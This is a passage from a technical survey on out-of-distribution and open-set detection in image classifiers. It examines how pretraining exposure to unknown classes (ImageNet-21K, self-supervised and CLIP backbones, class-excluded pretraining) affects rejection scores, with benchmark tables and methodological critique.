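Pretraining on a labelled class does not ensure that a detector will later reject that class as unknown. ImageNet-21K has a "fur seal" class, and a ViT classifier trained on its labels classified the Galápagos photographs as fur seals in 92% of cases and as sea lions in only 6%. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, which includes sea lions but no fur seals, the detector accepted nearly all of the photographs as known. Fine-tuning may have weakened the distinction between the two animals, or the distinction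 may remain in the features without affecting the score.

### A benchmark of 525 classifiers

In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) also took their unknown classes from ImageNet-21K. They tested 525 publicly available ImageNet-1K classifiers, mostly with the softmax score. Their main idea was to set the test's difficulty separately for each classifier.

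This choice was reasonable because an earlier test set, ImageNet-O, contains images chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50. All the other classifiers in the study did better on it than the ResNet-50, so it measures that network's particular weaknesses more than general difficulty.

Galil and colleagues first removed the known classes from ImageNet-21K, along with any class above or below a known one in the class hierarchy, such as "bear" when "brown bear" is known. They also removed duplicates and pairs that usually appear in the same photograph, such as pool balls and pool tables. This filtering was stricter than the Semantic Shift Benchmark's, but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found objects from known classes in 38.2% of the images they checked.

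The remaining procedure has four steps:

1. Take 200 images of each unknown class and set aside 50 of them for testing.
2. Compute the classifier's average confidence on the other 150. This is the severity of the class for that classifier, because an unknown class that gets high confidence is hard to reject.
3. Sort the classes by severity and form every group of 1,000 neighbouring classes in the list.
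4. Pick 11 groups at equal intervals, from severity 0 (the easiest) to severity 10 (the hardest), and measure the AUROC on each group's test images.

Two classifiers are therefore tested on different classes at the same severity level. Galil and colleagues argue that comparisons are still valid at the two ends of the scale. If classifier A scores higher on its own hardest group than B does on B's, A should also score higher than B on B's hardest group, since that group can't be harder for A than A's own hardest group. This assumes that the group with the highest average confidence also has the lowest AUROC, which will usually be true but need not be. The argument does not apply to the levels in between.

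Pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved AUROC in comparisons between models with the same architecture and otherwise identical training. It helped more than knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce another network's outputs, at severity levels 0 to 3, but less at most higher levels.

All the unknown classes come from ImageNet-21K, so the pretrained models had already trained on them with labels. Galil and colleagues do not discuss this. Their study has no group of unexposed classes like the nine in NINCO, so the gain from pretraining mixes the effect of exposure with the effect of better features. The severity levels make the two effects even harder to separate. If pretraining made a class much easier to reject, that class would move to a lower severity level for the pretrained model, and another class would take its place.

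There is little sign here that labelled exposure helps most with lookalikes, even though pretraining teaches the network to tell them apart. Distillation overtook pretraining at the harder levels. All the classifiers also labelled more than half of the photographs of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known class that the viceroy closely resembles, although the pretrained models had trained on "viceroy" as a separate ImageNet-21K class. The viceroy result is weak evidence, because a classifier without a "viceroy" output has to choose some known class, and "monarch" is the natural choice.

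ViT-L/32, a large Vision Transformer, was the best classifier at every level, and several other ViTs also outperformed every other architecture. Many of these had almost certainly been pretrained on ImageNet-21K. But Galil and colleagues also list a method by Chen, Hsieh and Gong that trains transformers without pretraining as successful, so a ViT doesn't seem to need exposure to ImageNet-21K to do well. Other ViTs did much worse despite training on a similar amount of data, and Galil and colleagues could not identify why.

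Accuracy was the best single predictor of AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across all the classifiers. Among the most accurate fifth, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the level. The narrower range of accuracies could explain some of this drop, and so could differences in pretraining, since the most accurate models are often pretrained on larger datasets.

### GHOST and COSTARR

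The two main 2025 papers on this test mostly avoid exposed backbones. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, introduced the score that van den Bergh and colleagues later used on networks trained from scratch. For the known class with the highest logit ℓ, let μ_i and σ_i be the mean and standard deviation of feature i over that class's training images. The score is

S(x) = ℓ ÷ Σ (|z_i − μ_i| ÷ σ_i), summed over all the features i.

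*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) introduced another score, described below. Both papers use ImageNet-1K as the known classes and include NINCO among their tests.

| Backbone | Method tested | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| MAE-H (a large ViT) | both | ImageNet-1K only |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | both | ImageNet-1K only |
| Swin-T, DenseNet-121 | GHOST | ImageNet-1K only |
| Hiera-H | COSTARR | ImageNet-1K only |
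| ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-L | COSTARR | not stated in the main paper |

Of the networks compared, only ConvNeXt-L might have been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, since ConvNeXt networks exist in versions with and without it. If it was, the extra data gave it no visible lead. With the COSTARR score, its area under the OSCR curve on NINCO was 76.1%, compared with 78.2% for ConvNeXtV2-H and 81.2% for Hiera-H. Those two networks are also newer and differ from it in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

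Neither paper's main results separate NINCO's 55 exposed classes from the nine unexposed ones. Separate results for a backbone trained only on ImageNet-1K would show how much harder one group is than the other for modern networks and scores, though not the effect of exposure, since that backbone was trained on neither group.

The GHOST paper also reports results on the Semantic Shift Benchmark. With MAE-H, the GHOST score had an AUROC of 84% on the easy split and 81% on the hard one, but 91% on NINCO. The easy split consists of distant classes, so it should be easier than NINCO, which includes many close lookalikes. Known objects in the easy split are probably lowering its figure. The COSTARR paper moves both splits to its supplement because they overlap with ImageNet-1K. This addresses known objects in the unknown images, but not the exposure to unknown classes that an ImageNet-21K backbone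 would introduce.

These results give a rough idea of how well a network can do without exposure to the unknown classes. On NINCO, MAE-H with GHOST had a false positive rate of 47%. The much smaller ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K and using the older Mahalanobis score, had a rate of 31.7% on the nine classes it had not been exposed to. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the GHOST rate covers all 64 classes and is calculated over images rather than averaged over classes. But they again suggest that ImageNet-21K pretraining helps even with unknown classes outside ImageNet-21K.

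COSTARR would be especially interesting to test on exposed backbones. Rabinowitz and colleagues observed that a classifier's last layer gives many features a weight close to zero for any particular class, so those features barely affect the logit even if an unknown image produces strange values in them. COSTARR therefore joins two vectors: the features themselves, and the features multiplied by the predicted class's weights. It measures the angle between this longer vector and its average for the class, and multiplies the resulting similarity by the logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In tests on three of the backbones, using both vectors worked better overall than using either alone.

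If pretraining left a backbone with features that respond to fur seals, fine-tuning might give those features almost no weight in the "sea lion" logit. The logit would then barely reflect the best evidence that the animal is a fur seal, while COSTARR would still use it. A test on fur seals and similar classes, using the same architecture with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, could show whether exposure to these classes leaves useful information that older scores don't capture.

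## Supervised and self-supervised backbones tested on classes they were pretrained on

The ImageNet-21K backbones in the previous tests had trained on labeled photographs of the unknown classes. A self-supervised backbone can train on the same photographs without the labels, so comparing the two kinds can show whether the labels matter. Miyai and colleagues compared them using backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1K. With a linear probe, the supervised backbones were much better at rejecting unknown classes they had seen in pretraining than the self-supervised ones, the worst of which did no better than chance.

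### Exposed classes in ordinary use

Miyai and colleagues call exposed unknowns "PT-OOD" (pre-trained out-of-distribution) data. They define these as images that resemble the pretraining data in both class and visual style but belong to none of the known classes. They argue that such images are worth testing because web applications often receive pictures like those in the pretraining data, light tuning preserves what the backbone learned about such pictures, and a malicious user could submit them deliberately.

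Miyai and colleagues give no figures for how often real applications receive exposed images. The concern about malicious users depends on whether the tests show that the recogniser accepts exposed images more often than other unknown images, because otherwise an attacker would gain nothing by choosing them.

### The backbones and the images

Miyai and colleagues used only backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1K because few self-supervised models pretrained on larger labelled datasets are public. They compared a supervised ResNet-50 with three self-supervised versions (BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2). They also compared a supervised ViT-S, a small Vision Transformer similar in size to ResNet-50, with two self-supervised versions (iBOT and DINO). They froze each backbone and trained a linear probe on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (objects) or Food-101 (dishes), with all images resized to 224 × 224 pixels.

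The exposed unknowns came from two sets of ImageNet-1K classes, ImageNet-30 and ImageNet-20-O. The photographs were from ImageNet's validation and test data, so the backbones had trained on the classes but not on these images. Miyai and colleagues removed classes that overlapped with the known ones, such as hot dogs when the known classes came from Food-101. For CIFAR-100, this left 13 of the 30 classes in ImageNet-30. They also removed photographs likely to show people, since CIFAR-100 has classes for men, women and children.

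The comparison used small scene images from iSUN and LSUN, and whichever CIFAR dataset was not supplying the known classes. All of these were treated as unexposed because they are blurred and look unlike the pretraining data. The CIFAR images don't qualify as unexposed under this report's definition, since nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes have counterparts in ImageNet-1K. The main comparison therefore changes the type of image at least as much as it changes exposure.

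The study has apparently not appeared in a journal or at a conference. In February 2026, the lead author's dblp page, *Atsuyuki Miyai*, still listed it only as a 2023 preprint. According to the project's GitHub page, *pt ood*, the code and data will be released "upon acceptance".

### The gap between supervised and self-supervised backbones

The table gives results in per cent, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. The last four columns show AUROC using the maximum softmax probability as the score. In the last two of these, the unknown classes were in the backbone's pretraining data.

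| Backbone | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | iSUN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 | ImageNet-20-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 76.5 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 76.3 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 71.9 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 49.2 | 53.9 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 75.7 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 89.5 | 90.8 |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 78.5 | 78.8 | 74.4 | 55.5 | 62.4 |
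| ViT-S, DINO | 76.5 | 78.2 | 73.3 | 56.6 | 64.0 |

On ImageNet-30, the supervised ViT-S scored 33 points higher than DINO, and the supervised ResNet-50 scored 31 points higher than MoCo v2. On the small images from iSUN and CIFAR-10, no self-supervised backbone scored more than six points below its supervised counterpart, and both self-supervised transformers scored higher than their counterparts on iSUN.

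BYOL, SwAV, iBOT and DINO all classified the known classes more accurately than the supervised backbone with the same architecture, but had a lower AUROC on the exposed classes. Miyai and colleagues take this as evidence that a strong classifier is not always good at rejecting unknown images. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) similarly concludes, with ImageNet-1K as the known classes, that more accurate pretrained backbones were not necessarily better at detection, even though their accuracy often differed by more than ten points.

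The gap between supervised and self-supervised backbones depends heavily on the known classes. With Food-101 as the known classes, the supervised ViT-S was only 4.8 points ahead of DINO on ImageNet-30, and with Caltech-101 it was 3.9 points ahead on ImageNet-20-O. MoCo v2 was 25 points behind the supervised ResNet-50 with Food-101 and 12 points behind with Caltech-101. So the transformers show a very large gap only when the known images are enlarged CIFAR pictures and the unknown images are full-sized photographs.

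Miyai and colleagues also tried other scores and a larger classifier on the ResNet-50 features. They report that the problem remained, but their figures are mixed. With CIFAR-100 known and ImageNet-30 unknown, the maximum logit lowered MoCo v2's AUROC to 35.8%, meaning the unknown photographs usually had higher top logits than the known images. But with DICE, a score that drops the less important contributions to each logit, SwAV reached 96.7%, close to the supervised backbone's 98.7%. When a three-layer network replaced the linear probe, the supervised backbone fell from 80.0% to 72.2%, almost level with SwAV at 72.0%. MoCo v2 stayed far behind in both cases.

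### How much of the gap comes from exposure?

An appendix to the paper adds a better control, with unknown images from iNaturalist and SUN, full-sized photographs selected to exclude ImageNet-1K classes. The known classes are those of CIFAR-10, and the score is the maximum softmax probability. The last column is the AUROC on ImageNet-30 minus the average AUROC on iNaturalist and SUN.

| ResNet-50 pretraining | ImageNet-30 (exposed) | iNaturalist | SUN | Difference |
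|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95.8 | 87.3 | 89.9 | +7.2 |
| BYOL | 86.0 | 83.6 | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| SwAV | 81.1 | 87.5 | 88.7 | −7.0 |
| MoCo v2 | 69.4 | 73.8 | 78.7 | −6.9 |

The supervised backbone did better on the exposed classes than on the unexposed ones, while SwAV and MoCo v2 did worse. Every backbone was tested on the same images, so a difference in difficulty between the sets can't by itself explain these opposite results. This is the best evidence in the paper that exposure with labels helps and that exposure without them can hurt. But the comparison covers only four backbones and three image sets, and supervised features may suit the objects in ImageNet-30 better than plants or landscapes.

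The same table shows that exposure cannot account for the whole gap. MoCo v2 was 26 points behind the supervised backbone on ImageNet-30, and it was still 11 to 14 points behind, about half as much, on the photographs of classes absent from pretraining.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) provides further evidence that labelled exposure helps. It used ImageNet-1K as the known classes and a set of ImageNet-21K classes as the unknown ones. AUROC jumped for the best ViT and ConvNeXt models, whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K, although accuracy barely changed. The paper attributes the jump to the models having seen the unknown classes in pretraining but, as in the other ImageNet-21K comparisons, the larger pretraining set could also have improved the features in general.

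Full fine-tuning almost closed the gap between self-supervised and supervised backbones. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and ImageNet-30 as the unknown ones, MoCo v2 rose from 69.4% to 93.0%, against 97.1% for the supervised ResNet-50. DINO rose from 80.0% to 99.1%, against 99.4% for the supervised ViT-S. Miyai and colleagues attribute the change to catastrophic forgetting of the exposed classes. Fort and colleagues had earlier found a gap of about four points between DINO and a supervised backbone after full fine-tuning.

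Forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the supervised backbones scored high because of labelled exposure, forgetting should have lowered their scores, but both scores rose slightly. Fine-tuning with labels probably gave the self-supervised features some of the class structure they lacked, and it adapted every backbone to enlarged CIFAR images.

### CLIP and OpenCLIP

Miyai and colleagues repeated the test with CLIP and with OpenCLIP, a version trained on about two billion image-caption pairs. The table gives AUROC in per cent for ViT-B/16 backbones with linear probes. All results use CIFAR-100 as the known classes and the softmax score.

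| Pretraining | ImageNet-30 | ImageNet-20-O | iNaturalist | Places | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 93.4 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| CLIP | 68.0 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 73.5 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 73.3 | 73.1 |

CLIP was slightly more accurate than the supervised backbone on CIFAR-100 (82.4% against 80.3%) but much worse at rejecting unknown classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, a ResNet-50 version of CLIP reached 61.1% on ImageNet-30, against 95.8% for the supervised ResNet-50.

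Miyai and colleagues assume that CLIP's 400 million web images cover most kinds of natural photograph, so they treat all five sets of unknowns as exposed, which leaves no unexposed set for comparison. CLIP's low scores could come from exposure without class labels, or from a poor match between its features and the softmax score. OpenCLIP trained on about five times as many images and did 5 to 12 points better on every set, so more exposure was not associated with worse rejection here.

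Pretraining without class labels doesn't always lead to poor detection. In the CIFAR-10 test by Bhatti and colleagues, a linear probe on CLIP rejected the unknown classes much better than one on a supervised ResNet-50, although the small input images may have disadvantaged the ResNet. Self-supervised backbones also did reasonably well on small images in the tests by Miyai and colleagues. How they handle full-sized photographs of exposed classes is still disputed.

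### Are the features really scattered?

Miyai and colleagues explain the gap with the cluster hypothesis. Pretraining with labels keeps the images of an exposed class together and away from the known classes, while self-supervised pretraining scatters them, so the linear probe assigns some of them to a known class with high confidence. They describe exposed classes as having low "linear separability" in self-supervised features.

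Miyai and colleagues measured only the effect of this on confidence. Their histograms show that the self-supervised and supervised backbones gave similar confidence to known images, but the self-supervised ones gave much higher confidence to exposed unknowns. They illustrate the concentrated and scattered classes with a drawing, explaining that the usual two-dimensional projections can't show the decision boundaries. They don't report any other measurement of how widely an exposed class spreads or how well a linear classifier separates it.

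At least for DINO, other evidence is hard to reconcile with a lack of linear separability. The DINO paper reports that a linear classifier on the frozen features comes within a few points of a supervised network's accuracy on ImageNet-1K. DINO's features must therefore separate the exposed classes from one another almost as well as supervised features do, yet DINO's AUROC was 33 points lower.

The scattering account must also distinguish being close to known images from being inside a known class's region, since an unknown photograph can be far from every known image and still get a confident label. The nearest-neighbour results below suggest that this happened with the CIFAR datasets. Scattering would make it likely that some images of an exposed class land inside a known class's region but far from any known image. A tight cluster could land there too, and the recogniser would then accept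 the whole class.

Other researchers have measured a related property called neural collapse. In a strongly collapsed network, the features of each class shrink towards their mean, and the classifier's weights line up with the class means. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares an earlier and a later layer of the same network, with 100 ImageNet classes as the known ones. In one version of the network, the more collapsed layer was better at detecting data from eight other datasets as unknown (an average error of 69.5%, against 90.6% for the less collapsed layer) but worse at classifying those datasets (84.4% against 57.4%).

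That is a measured instance of the trade-off Miyai and colleagues describe, in which features that transfer well are worse for detection. But the comparison does not depend on pretraining with the unknown classes. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) also reports that nearest-neighbour detection usually improves when training uses labels for the known classes. Labels can therefore help even if the unknown classes were never labelled, and this may explain part of the supervised advantage on ImageNet-30.

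Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured collapse in 40 linear probes on frozen backbones, half on CLIP and half on the self-supervised DINOv2. The mismatch between class means and classifier weights was 0.61 to 1.29 on their scale, compared with 0.03 to 0.13 for convolutional networks trained with labels. This fits the idea that pretraining without class labels leaves features loosely clustered. However, transformers fine-tuned with labels had a mismatch of 0.85 to 1.27, so loose clustering is not limited to backbones pretrained without labels.

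Differences between architectures also make it less clear that compression explains good rejection. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* found that, among widely used ImageNet-1K backbones, only ResNet-50 compressed its features in the later layers enough to make new classes harder to classify. Yet with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and ImageNet-30 as the unknown ones, the supervised ResNet-50 scored almost ten points lower than the supervised ViT-S. If compression were the main reason for good rejection, ResNet-50 should have scored higher. However, the two networks differ in other ways, and none of these studies measured how tightly the unknown classes seen in pretraining cluster, which is what the explanation is about.

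### Nearest neighbours in the raw features

Miyai and colleagues propose rejecting images by applying a nearest-neighbour score directly to the backbone's raw features, without the linear probe. Sun and colleagues had introduced this score for networks trained on the known classes. When the known classes came from either CIFAR dataset and the unknown classes from ImageNet, all seven backbones reached an AUROC of at least 99.95%. On the hardest of these tests, MoCo v2 went from 49.2% with the softmax score to 100.0% with the nearest-neighbour score.

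A detector that measured only blur might match these perfect results. The known images are CIFAR pictures enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels, which blurs them, while the unknown images are sharp photographs.

The results on blurred unknowns support this objection. With CIFAR-10 known and CIFAR-100 unknown, both sets were enlarged in the same way, and the nearest-neighbour AUROC was only 77% to 84% for the four ResNet-50 backbones. The softmax score did better on all four, at 85% to 88%. Another score, which measures how far an image's features extend in directions where known images vary little, showed the same pattern, reaching almost 100% on ImageNet-30 but only 73% to 76% on CIFAR-100.

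Caltech-101 and Food-101 are a fairer test because their images are ordinary photographs. The table shows AUROC in per cent. The unknowns are ImageNet-20-O for Caltech-101 and ImageNet-30 for Food-101.

| Backbone | Caltech-101, softmax | Caltech-101, nearest neighbours | Food-101, softmax | Food-101, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 97.5 | 97.9 | 93.6 | 99.9 |
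| ResNet-50, BYOL | 94.8 | 97.4 | 87.0 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 92.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 85.4 | 96.4 | 68.7 | 99.8 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 98.6 | 98.6 | 88.8 | 99.8 |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 95.8 | 97.1 | 86.5 | 99.8 |
| ViT-S, DINO | 94.7 | 97.9 | 84.0 | 99.9 |

Blur can't explain the near-perfect results on Food-101, but all the known images there show prepared food, and almost none of the unknown ones do. Telling a plate of food from a volcano or an ambulance is much easier than recognising that a dish is new, so this test also provides little evidence about detecting closely related classes.

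Caltech-101 is the most informative of the four because it covers many kinds of object. The nearest-neighbour score raised the AUROC by 11 points for MoCo v2 and by about one to four points for the other self-supervised backbones, but made almost no difference to the supervised ones. The method seems to help with exposed classes in ordinary photographs, but by far less than the CIFAR results suggest. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the AUROC rose from 86.4% to 90.4% on Caltech-101, compared with 61.1% to 98.9% when CIFAR-10 was known and ImageNet-30 unknown. Even the Caltech-101 gain may be partly due to differences in style between the two datasets, since Caltech-101 pictures often show a single centred object.

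Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, found the same weakness in datasets that each cover one narrow domain, such as medical scans, satellite images or crops. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, a nearest-neighbour detector using frozen pretrained features wrongly accepted 0.9% of images from other domains, but 79.7% of images from new classes within the same domain. These domains may be rare in the pretraining data, so the result doesn't show how well the method separates closely related classes that the backbone has already seen.

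Yang and colleagues therefore use pretrained features to reject images from other domains, and a second stage, a classifier trained on the known classes, to look for new classes within the domain. Miyai and colleagues reach a similar compromise with ViM, a score that combines features and logits. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, ViM scored 100% on ImageNet-30 for all four ResNet-50 backbones and about 90% on CIFAR-100, and it had the best average of the 12 scores they compared. Using frozen DINOv2 and CLIP backbones, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that ViM was the best single score for close unknowns on three of their four known datasets. For distant unknowns, a version of the Mahalanobis distance was best on three of the four.

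The last layer's features may also leave out useful evidence. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) combines the nearest-neighbour score with a measure of how unusual an image's path through the network's layers is. For DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP, this lowered the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate by 13 points on average.

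## Experiments that removed the unseen classes before pretraining

Researchers can pretrain the same network with and without the test's unknown classes, then compare the two versions on the same test. This avoids the differences in class difficulty that complicated the results from the zero-shot splits and NINCO. Few researchers have done this because pretraining is expensive, and they have mostly measured how well the network classifies or groups images, not how well it rejects images from unknown classes.

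### What a controlled test needs

Taking classes out of the pretraining data does three things at once. The backbone no longer trains on the unknown classes, it trains on fewer images, and those images are less varied. If A is the score on the test, and e, n and v are the losses from these three changes, then

A(full) − A(excluded) = e + n + v.

Only e is an effect of exposure. To isolate it, a researcher needs a third backbone, a matched control, whose pretraining data lacks equally many classes and images that have nothing to do with the unknown classes. The control suffers the losses n and v but keeps the exposure, so

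A(control) − A(excluded) = e.

Suppose the bird app's AUROC is 90% with the full backbone, 84% with the class-excluded one and 88% with the control. Exposure to the excluded classes then accounts for four points of the six-point gap, and the smaller pretraining set for the other two.

Removing an equal number of other classes as a control assumes that any two sets of classes of the same size add the same variety, which is doubtful. A backbone pretrained without 50 species of bird has had less training on beaks and feathers. Removing 50 kinds of furniture instead would not reproduce that loss, so the control would make exposure to the unknown classes look more important than it is.

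A crossed design would avoid this. The researcher splits the unknown birds into two groups and pretrains one backbone without group 1 and another without group 2. Both backbones lack the same number of bird species, and each group is exposed in one backbone but not in the other. If A₁ is the score of the backbone pretrained without group 1, and A₂ that of the other, the effect of exposure is

e = ½ [(A₂(group 1) − A₁(group 1)) + (A₁(group 2) − A₂(group 2))].

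This takes two pretraining runs instead of three. It measures the effect of exposure to the species themselves, while some of their relatives remain in the pretraining data.

Either design also needs repeated runs, because two backbones pretrained on identical data from different random starting weights will score slightly differently. Researchers must also decide which pretraining classes match the unknown ones. Removing a class by its label leaves behind any photographs in which the same object appears in the background.

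### Grouping new office objects

*Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (Wen and Brbić, 2024) compared a backbone pretrained on all classes with one pretrained without the unseen classes, but had no matched control. The test used Office-31, a dataset of 31 kinds of office object photographed in three settings, or domains: Amazon product pictures, photographs from a good camera and photographs from a webcam. One domain supplies labelled images of the known classes, and another supplies unlabelled images of both known and new classes.

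The task is harder than rejection because the system must also sort the new objects into groups. Wen and Brbić's method, CROW, first clusters the unlabelled images by their features, with the total number of classes given in advance. It then assigns each labelled image to the nearest cluster. CROW treats clusters that receive many images of a known class as that class, and the rest as new classes. Finally, it fine-tunes the network on both sets of images.

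Accuracy on the new classes is calculated by pairing clusters with true classes in whichever one-to-one arrangement gives the highest accuracy. If the system puts all the staplers and scissors into a single new cluster, it has correctly rejected them all as unknown, but only one of the two classes can count as correct. The accuracy therefore can't be converted into an AUROC.

Wen and Brbić trained two supervised ResNet-50 backbones, one on all of ImageNet and one on ImageNet without the classes that match the new objects. For "desk chair", for example, they removed the classes for desks, barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

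| Pretraining data | Known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 79.5 | 56.4 |
| ImageNet without the new classes | 79.6 | 55.8 |

The difference on the new classes is 0.6 points, which Wen and Brbić call marginal. They add that the second backbone had also trained on fewer and less varied images, so exposure to those classes can't explain the whole difference.

The number of test images gives a rough idea of the sampling error. Office-31 has about 3,000 images in the Amazon domain and at most about 1,000 in each of the others. If half of them show new classes, the test has at most about 2,500 distinct images of new objects. The standard error of an accuracy of 56% is then

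√(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 2,500) ≈ 1.0 point.

Both backbones are tested on the same images, so the standard error of the difference between them depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If these are a share q of the total, the standard error is about √(q ÷ 2,500), or 0.6 points for q = 10% and 0.9 points for q = 20%. At q = 10%, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.8 points, so the result is consistent with no effect but also with an effect of nearly two points.

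Even that interval is probably too narrow, because clustering errors affect whole groups of examples at once. If there were 15 new classes of equal size, merging one into another's cluster would lower the score for that pair of domains by 6.7 points. Averaged over the six possible pairs of domains, the drop would still be 1.1 points, nearly twice the reported difference. Wen and Brbić give one figure for each backbone, with no spread over repeated runs, and don't say how many classes were new in this experiment.

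The missing control matters less here than it might. Accuracy on the known classes was the same with both backbones, which suggests that the smaller pretraining set did little general damage. Also, if pretraining on fewer, less varied images can only lower the score, then exposure to the unknown classes accounts for at most the 0.6 points measured, apart from chance.

If the cluster hypothesis is right, a method that starts by looking for clusters should clearly benefit from exposure to the unknown classes during pretraining. The method barely benefited, which is some evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, at least for objects whose ImageNet matches are as loose as barber chairs for desk chairs.

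CROW uses the unlabelled images of the new classes for clustering and fine-tuning, so even the class-excluded network trains on them before it is scored. An open-set recogniser never trains on the unknown classes, so excluding them from pretraining could reduce its performance more. The results are therefore limited evidence about rejection.

### A backbone pretrained on 611 classes

A much larger removal comes from research on class-incremental learning, in which a network learns classes in batches, called tasks, and loses access to most of the earlier training images. At the end it must choose among all the classes it has learned. In *Open-World Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. To keep the pretrained backbone from having prior knowledge of the test classes, they manually removed 389 ImageNet-1K classes that were similar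 or identical to classes in the three datasets. They pretrained a small Vision Transformer, DeiT-S/16, on the other 611. They then trained only its normalisation layers and small added layers, called adapters, and kept the rest of the network frozen.

With this backbone, DER++ and PASS, the two strongest existing methods in the comparison, reached average accuracies of 66.9% and 68.3% over five experiments, compared with 46.9% and 32.4% without pretraining. A table in the same paper gives the accuracies without pretraining as 46.5% and 30.6%. The matching classes were absent from pretraining, so exposure to the test classes can't explain gains of 20 and 36 points unless the manual search missed many matches.

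But part of the gain may come from the network architecture. A follow-up paper, *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023), lists many of the same results without pretraining and identifies the network as a ResNet-18, so the comparison changes both the architecture and the pretraining. Kim and colleagues also did not test a backbone pretrained on all 1,000 classes, so their figures can't show how much removing classes reduced accuracy.

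Lin and colleagues made that comparison by testing the same architecture pretrained on the full ImageNet. They used both ordinary joint training, on all the classes at once, and their own incremental method, TPL. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with the 611-class backbone before the arrow and the full-ImageNet backbone after it.

| Test | Joint training | TPL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 95.8 → 96.9 | 92.3 → 94.9 |
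| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 82.8 → 83.6 | 76.5 → 82.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 82.8 → 83.6 | 76.3 → 80.9 |
| TinyImageNet, 5 tasks | 72.5 → 85.6 | 68.6 → 84.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | 72.5 → 85.7 | 67.2 → 83.9 |

On average, TPL reached 57.5% without pretraining, 76.2% with the 611-class backbone and 85.2% with the full one. About two thirds of the total gain therefore remained after the exclusion, though the same caveat about the ResNet-18 applies.

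The remaining nine points are the sum e + n + v, and here n and v could be large. Removing 389 classes, at roughly 1,300 images each, cut about half a million photographs, or 39% of the pretraining set. Neither paper has a matched control, although one could be made by instead removing 389 unrelated classes from the other 611.

The full backbone had trained on exactly the TinyImageNet classes with labels, and probably on many of the same photographs at a larger size. The 13-point gap in joint training on TinyImageNet may therefore owe as much to familiar photographs as to familiar classes. On the two CIFAR datasets, whose photographs come from elsewhere, joint training lost only about one point when the matching classes were missing from pretraining, so any effect of exposure to those classes on ordinary classification is likely small.

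TPL lost more than joint training in every row. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, the full backbone added 5.9 points to TPL's score but less than one point to joint training's. TPL depends on something close to rejection, because it has a separate model for each task and each model must detect when an image belongs to a different task. It does this by comparing the image's distance from the task's own classes with its distance from saved examples of other tasks. If those models separate familiar classes better than unfamiliar ones, seeing the classes during pretraining would help TPL more than it would help an ordinary classifier.

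A simpler explanation, though, is that incremental methods rely more on the pretrained features. In joint training, the adapters learn from all the classes together and can make up for weaknesses in the frozen backbone. An incremental method trains on five or ten classes at a time, so a smaller and less varied pretraining set would hurt it more, even if exposure to the classes during pretraining made no difference.

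### Removing 153 classes related to CIFAR-10

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* removed fewer classes and included a comparison with full ImageNet from the start. The researchers shrank ImageNet-1K to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and used the WordNet hierarchy to identify 153 classes related to CIFAR-10. Most of their experiments used all 1,000 classes, but they repeated three on CIFAR-10 with a backbone pretrained on only the remaining 847.

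The first experiment concerned adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to make a classifier fail. Adversarial pretraining on the full set raised accuracy on such images from 45.8% to 57.4%. In a quick check with a smaller network, leaving out the classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered this accuracy by only 1.04 points. The paper concludes that the benefit doesn't rely on seeing related images.

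In the second experiment, the researchers replaced some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with wrong ones, at 11 levels of severity, and measured the area under the error curve (lower is better). The area was 28.7% without pretraining, 15.9% with the full backbone and 14.5% with the class-excluded one. The class-excluded backbone did slightly better despite less pretraining data and no exposure to the excluded classes, most likely by chance. If so, differences of about a point between single pretraining runs mean little.

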